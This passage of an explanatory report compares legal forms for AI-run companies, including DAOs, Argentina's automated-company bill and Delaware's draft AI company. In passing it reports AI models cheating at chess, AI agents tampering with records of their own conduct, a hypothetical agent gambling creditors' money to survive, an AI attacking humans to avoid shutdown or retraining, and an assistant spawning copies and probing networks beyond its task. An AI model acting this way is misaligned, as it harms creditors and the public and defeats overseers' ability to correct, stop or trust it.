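In a separate case, customers sued token holders after a hacker tricked one of the project's developers into giving up access and stole about $55 million in November 2021. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego allowed the customers to argue that holders of the governance tokens were partners in a general partnership. If they were, a victim could seek the whole loss from any one holder, as the bank could have done with Ruth or Carl if they had never formed a company.

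| | Who owns | Who decides | Who works | Who buys | Who answers when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC with no members | Nobody | The program | People or machines it hires | Vending machine customers, in Bayern's example | The company's property; perhaps the founder |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Each other | The program | As above | As above | The companies' property; perhaps the founder |
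| The DAO | Token holders | Token holders, after the curators' checks | Slock.it and the curators; contractors, had it funded any | Nobody yet | Nobody in court; Ethereum's users reversed the loss |
| Ooki DAO | Token holders | Token holders | Developers | Traders | The association; perhaps its token holders |

Bayern's argument suggests that a company may not legally need an owner, but nobody has tested it on a company in trouble. When the two DAOs got into trouble, people had to step in. Ethereum's developers and users overrode The DAO's code, while the CFTC and the court looked for people behind Ooki DAO and found its founders. A memberless LLC would be harder to deal with in this way, because its founder could have disappeared and it would have no token holders with a reason to repair it.

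### State laws for DAOs

Limited liability is one way to protect a DAO's token holders. In 2018 Vermont created a type of LLC that can use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance. Wyoming went further in 2021 by including DAOs in its definition of an LLC, and legislators in other states soon introduced similar bills, according to *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023). Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire have since passed their own laws. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Argentina's bill for automated companies also covers DAOs.

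To register in Wyoming, a DAO states that it is a DAO in its articles of organisation, the document that creates an LLC. In 2024 the state added a legal form for nonprofit blockchain networks. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that a clinic at the school has explored whether an AI could act as a Wyoming DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest.

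Some supporters of DAOs opposed registration. MetaLeX's *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster* objected that the 2021 bill would bring back the lawyers, registered agents and state officials that DAOs were supposed to make unnecessary. It would, but a registered agent can also accept legal papers from a plaintiff, so the CFTC would not have needed to deliver its papers through a chat box.

Wyoming's lawmakers also seem to have learned from The DAO. As first passed, the 2021 statute let a program manage a DAO only if the program could be updated. It also provided for a DAO to dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. Ruth's vending machine company would easily stay active, but it might not meet the first condition if she left nobody able to change the program.

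## Argentina's bill for automated companies

Bayern's ownerless company relied on gaps in American statutes. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered to let people create one openly. But the bill he had sent to Congress in late May would let AI systems run a company's daily business while still requiring at least one member and a human administrator.

### What Milei announced and what the government drafted

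PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Milei made his offer in a *Financial Times* article of 4 June, to which his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. He promised to leave AI largely unregulated, keep corporate taxes low and create a legal category for "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots. Futurism quoted him as saying that in these companies "human shareholders may participate, but are not required". According to the aicounsel blog post *Law, Updated, Plus Machine*, Milei called limited liability a precondition for such companies. He also criticised the San Diego case in which customers sued a DAO's token holders as partners, because it stripped participants of limited liability.

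Article 14 of the government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), creates the automated company, which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents "without requiring employees or human resources for its ordinary operation". The company must declare this in its articles and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. The draft never mentions a non-human corporation. Article 14's only rule on liability is that the company "answers with its assets" for damage its AI systems cause to others.

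Ordinary company law governs everything else. A company needs at least one member, which may be a human or another company, and it must publish its members' names. Milei's phrase about optional human shareholders is therefore accurate for a company's direct owners. If the Argentine registry accepted one of Bayern's memberless American LLCs as a company's only member, no human would own the company or the LLC.

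Under article 88, "one or more natural or legal persons" administer the company. If the administrator is itself a company, article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently. An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so the May draft does not support the conclusion of University of Buenos Aires researchers, reported in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, that the bill allowed boards made up of AI agents. Corporate lawyers told Reuters that the bill requires a human administrator, in a report CNA carried on 3 July. Lawrence Cunningham, the Delaware governance scholar, said in the same report that removing human agency entirely would have been too wild a first step.

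Article 102 allows administrators to let AI systems make decisions as well as carry them out, but the use of AI "does not exclude or limit the liability of the administrators", who must configure the system and supervise its results. Under Article 101, administrators are liable only for harm they cause through fault or intent, and they do not guarantee the company's debts.

| | Milei's article | The May draft |
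|---|---|---|
| Who owns | Human shareholders optional | At least one member, which may be another company |
| Who decides | AI agents or robots | AI systems, under a human administrator |
| Who works | AI agents or robots | No employees needed for ordinary operation |
| Who buys | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who answers when something goes wrong | The company, with limited liability | The company's property; the administrator if at fault |

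The two columns differ most in the second row. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told Reuters that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. Such a shop could register under article 14 without changing who controls it.

### Kargieman's safeguards

The bill also leaves out much of the proposal behind it. Emiliano Kargieman, founder of the satellite company Satellogic, wanted a company run by AI to have insurance, a committee of jointly liable humans, and an off switch. He later told senators that such companies need more regulation than traditional ones, according to a letter from civil society groups described in Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026).

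Article 14 requires no insurance, and article 30 lets the members set the company's capital freely. One administrator can take the place of the committee, with a substitute if the company has no supervisory body. The members can normally dismiss an administrator at any time without giving a reason. But neither article 14 nor the rules on administrators require the company to ensure that someone can stop the AI system itself. The duty to supervise in article 102 comes closest to Kargieman's switch, though a person can supervise a system diligently and still have no quick way to turn it off.

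### The bill in the Senate

The Senate's committee on general legislation held its first hearing on 24 June and did not issue a report at the end of it, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026) quotes from the transcript, in which Sturzenegger told the senators that an automated company was a subtype of the *sociedad anónima*, the ordinary Argentine share company, and had all the same duties. Article 14 is broader than he described, since it covers every type of company in the bill.

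Businesses as well as activists objected. The Argentine Industrial Union asked the government to withdraw both the automated company and the bill's new form for DAOs. Legal experts warned the committee that nobody could attribute liability to a system unless an identifiable human was behind each important decision. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, promised to add a responsible person, natural or legal, which La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* described as a U-turn.

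Bullrich spoke of requiring the managing body to include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. The draft already did part of this, since articles 88 and 92 require a natural or legal person on that body, with a human being behind any company that takes the post. Allied senators brought a further condition to the talks, that responsibility not disappear behind a program or the company's own assets, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. Meeting that condition would mean changing article 101 as well as article 14, because the company still bears most losses if a named human pays only when at fault.

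In September more than thirty organisations asked Bullrich to delete the automated company and the DAO from the bill. They also wanted article 102 to require documented human authorisation before an AI system took any significant action for a company. The promised amendments had still not appeared, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would combine automated companies with rules on human responsibility.

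As of early December 2026 the Senate had not voted on the government's bill, and it seems unlikely to do so this year. The president has called Congress into extraordinary session from 1 to 31 December, when it can consider only the subjects he lists. The companies bill is not among the eleven items listed in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026).

### An automated company that cannot pay

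Suppose Ruth moves her vending machine business to Buenos Aires and registers it under the May draft as Meriendas Automatizada. She is its only member, and Marta, an accountant, is its administrator. An AI agent buys the sandwiches, sets the prices and controls the refrigerators. Ruth has promised 40,000 in capital but has paid in only a quarter, the default under article 32.

To save electricity, the agent lets the refrigerator in one machine run too warm. Over four days, ten customers a day fall ill, and a court awards 12,500 in damages to each of the forty. The company now owes its customers 500,000 and a bank 100,000. Its property is worth 90,000, and the liquidator can make Ruth pay the missing 30,000. If the creditors rank equally, they recover 20 per cent of what they are owed, so the customers share 100,000 and lose the other 400,000.

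Ruth owes nothing more unless a judge sets aside the company's separate personality. Article 3 allows this when someone has used a company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent, but judges must apply it narrowly. A vending business that had too little money to cover a rare accident might not meet this test.

If Marta ignored four days of temperature warnings, the customers can sue her for failing to supervise the system. If she had set up sensible alarms and the agent bypassed them, she has probably done her duty and owes nothing. Even if the customers win, she may not have the 400,000 to pay them.

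Kargieman's safeguards would help these customers. Insurance would pay them if the policy covered at least 400,000. If a committee were jointly liable, they could collect the whole sum from any member who had it. An off switch would reduce the harm. If somebody had used it after the first day, only ten people would have fallen ill, the company would have owed 225,000 in total, and everyone would have recovered about 53 per cent, leaving the customers with an unpaid loss of about 58,000.

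The civil society groups' amendment would probably have done less, because changing one refrigerator's temperature by a few degrees does not seem like a significant corporate action, so the agent would not have needed Marta's permission. If the senators instead made Marta guarantee the company's debts, few accountants would take the job without insurance, so this requirement might indirectly bring back Kargieman's first safeguard.

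### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June with "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood", according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*. He argued against the company in Milei's article, which could buy, hire, sue and donate to political campaigns with no human involved.

Harari expected AI-run companies to be good at finding loopholes. He cited tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit group, in which AI models cheated at chess when they were about to lose to a stronger program. A human chief executive wants the company to succeed but also wants to stay out of prison, whereas an AI has no life outside the company to protect. Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood* reports, in translation, Harari's fear that an AI might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would end its existence. He ended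 with the Dutch East India Company's conquest of Jacatra and warned that Argentina could become an "AI state" in which non-human corporations might in effect rule the people.

Milei replied on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, there is a stronger case for making them legal persons, because victims could then claim against identifiable property. He wrote that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001 after accounting fraud. He added that the law could still "dissolve" an AI-run company, "attach its assets or hold it liable".

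He also thought Harari had contradicted himself. If bankruptcy is death to an AI, he argued, the AI has more to lose than a human executive who risks prison, so it should obey the law and avoid risk.

Meriendas suggests that both of them are right, but about different moments. Suppose the agent wants only to keep the company going, and somebody offers it a bet on the currency market. The bet has a 1 in 10 chance of turning the company's 90,000 into 700,000, and otherwise the company loses everything. Before anyone falls ill, the company can pay its debts, so the agent, as Milei predicts, refuses a bet with a 90 per cent chance of ruin.

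Now suppose the customers have fallen ill but have not yet sued. The agent expects the company to owe 600,000 and to fail if it does nothing. It takes the bet because this raises the company's chance of survival from zero to 10 per cent. Without the bet, the creditors would have shared 120,000. With it, they have a 10 per cent chance of receiving 600,000 and otherwise get only Ruth's missing 30,000, an average of 87,000. An agent that tries to keep the company alive can therefore start taking risks at the creditors' expense once the company is failing, even if it was careful before.

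Ruth might be tempted by the same bet, since she would keep 100,000 if it paid off and lose little more if it failed. Owners of failing companies have gambled with their creditors' money since limited liability began. But Marta would have to explain the bet to a court afterwards. She could be personally liable, and article 100 bars the administrators of a bankrupt company from such posts for a year. Harari's argument is about a company with no one in Marta's position, so it has less force against the May draft, although it shows why Marta needs enough control over the agent to stop the bet.

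Of Milei's three remedies, attaching the company's assets gives the customers 100,000. Holding the company liable gives them a judgment for 500,000 that it cannot pay, and dissolving it prevents further harm only if nobody installs the same agent in another company. These remedies are still better than a claim against a program with no known owner and no property in its name, which is the comparison Milei has in mind. But if Ruth had run the machines without forming a company, the customers could have pursued her own house and savings, so they are better off with the company only if nobody could have found her.

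Registration also does not guarantee that a company will have much property to find. Milei expects AI to make businesses easier to start and therefore to produce smaller firms, which he sees as a protection against concentrated power. But smaller firms would usually have fewer assets with which to compensate their victims.

### Property as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend legal rights for AI systems on different grounds. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider capable AIs with goals that conflict with ours. Humans might want to switch such an AI off or retrain it, and the AI would have reason to prevent this by disabling them first. Neither side can trust the other's promise to hold back. The following payoffs, with the AI's first, are invented but have the structure they describe:

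| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves humans alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| The AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI does better by attacking whether or not the humans attack, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if they don't and 1 instead of 0 if they do. The same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1, though both would prefer 3.

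Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Humans and AIs could then profit from trading with each other, and either side would lose that profit by attacking. If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, peace goes from being worth 3 to 6, while a surprise attack is still worth 5. Mutual attack remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. But a side that expects peace now has reason to keep it, and repeated small trades can build that expectation.

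The argument applies whether or not AIs deserve rights, but it requires that the AI have goals that money can advance and that it continue to gain more from trade with humans than it could take by force. The second condition becomes harder to meet as AIs grow stronger.

An automated company in Argentina would not satisfy the proposal as it stands, because the rights would belong to the company rather than the AI agent. Meriendas' profits go to Ruth, and the agent gains nothing from them unless somebody has made profit its goal. If the agent could keep part of what it earns, it would have a reason, while the business is healthy, to treat its customers well and pay its suppliers, because they might otherwise stop dealing with it.

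After the poisoning, the agent loses that reason, because everything it earns will go to creditors for years. Insolvency law can partly restore the reason. Suppose the machines can earn 75,000 a year if the agent keeps running them, and the creditors agree to take 60,000 and leave the agent 15,000 to work for. Ignoring interest, the creditors would be repaid in full after ten years, including the 500,000 owed to customers, compared with 20 per cent if they closed the company now. But the customers would depend for a decade on the agent that made them ill, so they might reasonably prefer the smaller sum.

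This bargain works only if the agent cannot earn more elsewhere. An agent that can copy itself to a new company with no debts has little reason to spend ten years paying off the old company's debts. Arbel told Reuters that the Argentine bill should give AI agents a digital identity for their dealings with people and companies. That would let a future supplier find out what had happened at Meriendas.

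### Should a company be allowed to have no human owner?

Bayern suggested that ownerless companies might charge their customers less. Having no owner might also help victims. If Ruth had taken 200,000 in dividends before the accident, the company would have had that much less to compensate her customers. An ownerless company could have kept the money in reserve, though its program might equally have spent it on more machines.

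However, Ruth has a reason to watch the business, because she could lose her 40,000 and any future profits. She also has the authority to dismiss Marta or have the machines unplugged after the first complaints. Without her, the company would depend on an administrator whom no owner could replace.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, object to machine corporations in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026). One practical reason to take such an objection seriously is that a single software agent could manage thousands of companies, each with its own property and its own right to sue. If Meriendas had put each of its thirty machines into a separate company with 3,000 in property, the forty customers could have claimed against only one of those companies, unless a judge disregarded the separation between them. A human administrator for each company would slow the spread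 of such companies, but not by much if Marta could administer thousands at once.

People can nevertheless regain control of an ownerless company most easily when it becomes insolvent. Its creditors can ask a court to appoint a liquidator, who takes over from the program and sells the company's property. The creditors could also accept shares in place of what they are owed, which would give the company owners again.

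A solvent company with no owner is harder to deal with. Suppose Meriendas had never poisoned anyone and had grown for thirty years, paying every bill and fine on time and donating to politicians who opposed stricter food inspections. No creditor would have grounds to close it, and no shareholder could sell it or change its policy. Only the state could intervene. Milei trusts competition and the state's monopoly on force to keep such a company weak. But a government that had invited it in to attract investment, and now relied on its taxes, might be as reluctant to restrain it as the Dutch Republic was to restrain the VOC.

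## Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's draft law would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner (the "member"), so it would not allow the ownerless company that Milei described. A subcommittee of the state's AI Commission proposed the legislation in June 2026, and the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, according to Spotlight Delaware. The version dated 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let people form AICs only within a supervised trial.

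### One owner and one AI manager

Suppose Ruth wants an AI agent to run a business that supplies sandwiches to offices. She forms Ruth Holdings LLC, which applies to join the trial. If accepted, it becomes the only member of a new company, Lunch AIC. The agent chooses suppliers, signs contracts and can decide when to pay profits to Ruth Holdings. It must document every action in a signed record, though an electronic signature is enough. Ruth Holdings can read these records, retrain or replace the agent, or close the company. If Lunch AIC loses its agent, Ruth Holdings must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

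Lunch AIC must also be what the draft calls "adequately capitalized". Delaware's Secretary of State would set a minimum amount, which the June draft does not specify. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Lunch AIC owes $150,000. Lunch AIC's property must then be worth more than $250,000, and it must hold at least $100,000 in cash or in securities it can quickly sell. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. It cannot pay Ruth Holdings a dividend that would make it fail any of these tests.

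The trial would last 30 months, and each participant would have up to 24 months to complete its test. A committee including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the state's chief justice would choose the participants. Ruth Holdings would have to explain the risks to outsiders and swear that it could switch the agent off, a safeguard that Kargieman wanted and Argentina's bill left out. Ruth Holdings could ask for exemptions from state regulations, though the agency enforcing a rule could refuse. Lunch AIC could deal only with companies and other organisations, and it would have to warn them that the state did not endorse it. The Secretary of State could order Lunch AIC to dissolve, and the order could be appealed to the committee but not to a court.

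Some accounts of the trial describe safeguards that the June draft does not require, although the committee could make them conditions of entry. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, said that an attorney would review the agent's logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review of the proposal by the law firm Fasken, describes limits written into the agent's software that the agent must check before it acts. Fasken also asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can tamper with the evidence, as some agents recently have. This worry is harder to dismiss because the draft leaves the agent to keep the records of its own conduct.

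### What the company knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or meant to do. Suppose the agent tells an office that its chicken has stayed below 5 degrees, when the refrigerator has been at 12 for two days. To prove fraud, the office would normally have to show that somebody at the seller knew the statement was false, but there may be nobody at Lunch AIC who could have known.

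Section 81-103 fills this gap with two presumptions. A court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent meant to do what it did, and meant to cause any result that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

If the refrigerator's readings were in the agent's records, the office has a good case. But the words "can derive" cover much more. A capable model might have been able to work out from a supplier's accounts that the supplier was about to fail. Even if it never tried, a court could treat the company as having known this, though no human manager would have. The presumption of intent is also severe. Most people would foresee that warm chicken makes customers ill, so a court might treat the company's conduct as deliberate when the same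 conduct by a human would be careless. The draft does not explain how a company could rebut either presumption, and Fasken considers their practical effect uncertain.

Neither presumption applies to the owner. The presumptions make it easier to win a judgment against Lunch AIC, but they don't increase the assets it could use to pay.

### When the owner has to pay

Section 81-303 gives Ruth Holdings ordinary limited liability. If the company was adequately capitalised when it did the harm, creditors also cannot hold its owner liable solely by arguing that the company was only the owner's instrument or that it acted as the owner's legal agent.

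An owner loses this protection by using the company for fraud or for a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include violations the owner should have recognised. The owner also loses it by letting the company do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Ruth Holdings can still be liable under other law for its own conduct, such as carelessly choosing an unsuitable agent.

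The rules on capital could matter more than any of these exceptions. Under sections 81-402 and 81-403, the owner must add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose Lunch AIC has 400,000 and no debts, and then owes 2 million to people it has poisoned. If the required minimum is 100,000, the company needs more than 2.1 million to be adequately capitalised again, so Ruth Holdings would have to pay in at least 1.7 million.

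Read literally, the draft makes the owner cover the loss that limited liability is supposed to protect owners from. But section 81-303 also frees the owner from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to join the trial. Unless legislators resolve the conflict first, a court would have to decide which provision takes precedence.

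### Who owns the owner?

Section 81-201 bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC. Section 81-601 dissolves an AIC once it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this. These rules close the gap that Bayern used for his memberless LLC.

However, the member can be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC instead of a human. During the trial, only organisations may apply, and the applicant must serve as the member. A human therefore cannot be the member during the trial, which is why Ruth needed Ruth Holdings.

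The draft does not require a human owner above that company. However, the applicant must name an individual as its contact with the committee, and the member must have an individual representative who acts for it and accepts the authority of Delaware's courts. Neither individual has to own anything or pay for harm. A member that is a Delaware corporation would also have human directors, because the state's corporation statute requires them, but an LLC needs no directors.

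Software could therefore end up controlling both an AIC and its owner. If Ruth put a program in charge of Ruth Holdings and withdrew, and the LLC survived her departure, one AI agent would manage Lunch AIC and another would hold the owner's power to dismiss it. The draft also does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an LLC that owns a second AIC. Government Technology reports that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. Those might not prevent a human from starting one and leaving. The committee could reject such an applicant, but Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into ordinary law if the trial goes well, and there might then be no committee to review applicants.

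Whether the chain should have to end in a human depends on the purpose of requiring one. If the purpose is to compensate victims, a rich company with no human owner could do that better than a penniless person. If it is to have someone who can stop the agent, or explain why they didn't, a shareholder several companies away is little use. Making the member's representative responsible for switching the agent off would help more.

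### A-corps and the trouble with counting AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an AI-run company called an A-corp. Every A-corp would need identifiable human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. The three also want to identify the AI itself, which is harder.

In a hypothetical set in 2030, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that examined the routers no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

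Even counting the agents in this story is difficult. The copies might count as seventeen agents or one, depending on whether they share a goal, and agents built on different companies' models can work so closely that they act as one. Some agents last only minutes, while others have their models, instructions and memories replaced until nothing of the original is left. If an agent copies itself and one copy then does harm, it is unclear whether the other should bear the consequences. Two agents may also behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot reliably read those goals from the agents' code.

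An A-corp would avoid most of these questions by giving its AI manager a secret digital key. Banks and suppliers would treat an instruction as the company's only if it was signed with that key or with a more limited key that the manager had issued. The manager might let one helper inspect a network without changing it and let another spend up to $100. Investigators could later trace the signatures to the company and its owner without deciding how many agents took part. The company could not defend itself by claiming that a helper had exceeded its instructions, because the law would treat every signed action as the company's own.

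The key links an action to a human but gives the AI no reason to obey the law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on property to provide one. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If it can hold them only through an A-corp, it risks losing them by breaking the law or by giving the key to an AI that would spend them on something else. Managers would therefore share control mainly with AIs that had the same goals, and companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money. The surviving companies should each act like a single agent, so a fine would fall on the agent it was meant to deter.

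They have put a simulation online in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. It supports their assumption that agents respond to incentives, but not their prediction that A-corps will sort themselves into coherent agents. They think governments may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory, partly because the prediction also requires that agents have no easier way to get money and computing power. A badly run A-corp could also injure many people before going bankrupt.

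The Delaware draft has a weaker version of this system. Lunch AIC would give its customers a registration number and sign its records, but it would not need a key that a bank could check before accepting an instruction.

| | AIC during the trial | A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns | One Delaware company or other organisation | Identifiable humans |
| Who decides | An AI agent, which the owner can replace | AI managers that hold the key |
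| Who works | The AI agent and anyone it hires | AI agents and anyone they hire |
| Who buys | Companies and other organisations | Anyone |
| Who answers when something goes wrong | The company's property; the owner in some cases | The company's property; the owners in some cases |

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company with property to lose can still face the judgment-proof problem that weakened the slave's fund. Suppose an AIC has 1 million dollars, and its agent has a 5 per cent chance of doing 20 million dollars of harm to strangers. The expected harm is 1 million dollars. But the company can't pay more than it has, so it can expect to pay only 5 per cent of its 1 million, or 50,000 dollars.

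Suppose a safety system costing 300,000 would remove the risk. It would be worth the cost to society, since it would prevent an expected loss of 1 million. But the owner, who would have to pay for it, would save only 50,000 and end up 250,000 worse off.

Limited liability can also keep a business open when it ought to close. If the company earns 200,000 before any harm, its owner can expect to make 150,000, even though the business loses 800,000 on average when all the harm is counted. With the safety system, it would still lose 100,000 on average.

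A human manager might install the system anyway. But Fasken reports that critics of the AIC say reputation, job security and conscience also restrain human managers, besides the fear of prison that Harari mentioned. These motives matter most when a company has too little money for damages to deter it.

The state could require companies to hold more capital. If p is the chance of harm and K is the company's capital, preventing the harm saves the owner p × K on average, as long as K is smaller than the harm. With a 5 per cent chance, a precaution costing 300,000 pays for itself only if K is above 6 million. Rarer disasters require more capital. A 1 per cent chance of 100 million in harm has the same expected cost as a 5 per cent chance of 20 million, but the company would need more than 30 million in capital to justify the same precaution. Safe companies would have to hold this extra capital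 too, unless the state could tell them apart from dangerous ones. If their owners could earn 3 percentage points more elsewhere, an extra 5 million in capital would cost the owner of each safe company 150,000 a year.

Compulsory insurance would tie up less money. If the AIC had to insure the 19 million it could not pay itself, an insurer would need a premium of about 950,000 to break even, but could charge almost nothing if it had inspected the safety system and found that it worked. The owner would then spend 300,000 on the system to save 1 million, which is the premium plus the 50,000 it could otherwise expect to lose. An insurer that could not tell whether the system worked would have to charge everyone the same. The owner would again save only 50,000 by installing it, so victims would be compensated but the accidents would continue.

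The draft lets an AIC buy insurance but does not require it, and cover may be hard to find. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* reports that 2,369 filings to exclude generative AI from insurance policies were in force across 49 states in mid-2026. Specialist insurers might still sell separate policies. If none would cover a business at a price it could afford, the committee would have a good reason to keep that business out.

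Making the owner pay whatever the company cannot would work well if the owner were a parent company with 100 million, because it would face the whole expected loss. An owner with 3 million outside the company would save only 200,000 by preventing the harm, which is still too little to make prevention worthwhile. Ruth Holdings, if it owned nothing else, would save 50,000 as before. The draft requires applicants to prove that they have adequate capital of their own, but a permanent law without this check would encourage people to put risky AICs under owners with few assets.

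| Rule | What the safety system saves the owner | Does the owner buy it for 300,000? | What the victims can recover out of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of 1 million | 50,000 | No | 1 million |
| Capital of 7 million | 350,000 | Yes | 7 million |
| Insurance, and the insurer can inspect the system | 1 million | Yes | 20 million |
| Insurance, but the insurer cannot | 50,000 | No | 20 million |
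| Liable owner with 3 million | 200,000 | No | 4 million |
| Liable owner with 100 million | 1 million | Yes | 20 million |

Insurance looks like the best of these for small companies, if insurers can learn to judge AI agents. A regulator could also require the safety system. Under the draft, an owner that knowingly used its AIC to break such a rule would lose limited liability. But the trial exists partly to exempt companies from regulations, and Spotlight Delaware reports that two members of the subcommittee could not foresee which exemptions applicants would want.

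Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would give A-corps limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use them. They also argue that making an owner pay does not deter harm the owner had no practical way to prevent. Liability could still deter the owner from starting a business whose expected harm exceeds its profits. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need, and they want courts to be quick to hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little capital.

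### Critics, Congress and other states

Patibanda-Sanchez wrote the public case for the AIC with John Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses that want to use it. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them, and will do it offshore and anonymously if no American state gives them a legal home. The subcommittee's chair, Patrick Callahan, said in June that the bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its stock trading platforms. This shows that agents are already doing business, but also that they can do it within an ordinary company with human directors.

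David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem". TechRadar reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expected an "overly generous liability shield". Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thought the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models, as the calculation above predicts for owners with little to lose. Christopher Bruner, of the University of Georgia, told WHYY that nobody knew whether the committee would keep hazardous businesses out. The draft excludes only banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try.

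Critics also suspect that Delaware is motivated by revenue. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so a trial with a hundred of them would raise only $100,000. A permanent law would raise much more if people, or their agents, registered AICs by the hundred thousand. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out another conflict of interest: the official who would run the trial had written the plan with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware paid that firm $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media.

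On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer feared that the AIC would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless conduct, and that hidden interests could use the state's rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents by 9 November, including "internal AI chat logs", going back to January 2025, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*.

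Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Three days later, Meyer pointed out that an election was five days away and said the state would wait "till the political winds die down". Delaware does not appear to have published a fuller answer since. Comer will soon have less power to insist on one, because Democrats take control of the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Burns said concern about AI was not partisan and warned that Delaware's whole business of registering companies could collapse if Congress took over company law.

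The bill also faces obstacles in Delaware. In late October the full AI Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, which returns in January. Because the bill creates a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

Idaho and Utah have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed its law against AI personhood in 2022, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. An AIC could probably still do business there, like Ruth's vending machine LLC, although the draft comes closer to AI personhood than an ordinary LLC statute does. The draft counts the agent as a "person" in its role as manager and binds it to the operating agreement, but the agent could not own property or sue on its own behalf.

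These laws might not help people injured by an AIC either. A cyclist hit by Lunch AIC's van in Idaho could try to sue in Idaho because, unlike the company's customers, the cyclist would not have agreed to bring disputes to Delaware's Court of Chancery. The Idaho court might apply its own law to the accident, but under the draft, Delaware law decides whether the owner has to pay. If the court accepted that, the cyclist could still recover no more than Lunch AIC had, unless one of Delaware's exceptions applied.

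## Shops managed by an AI

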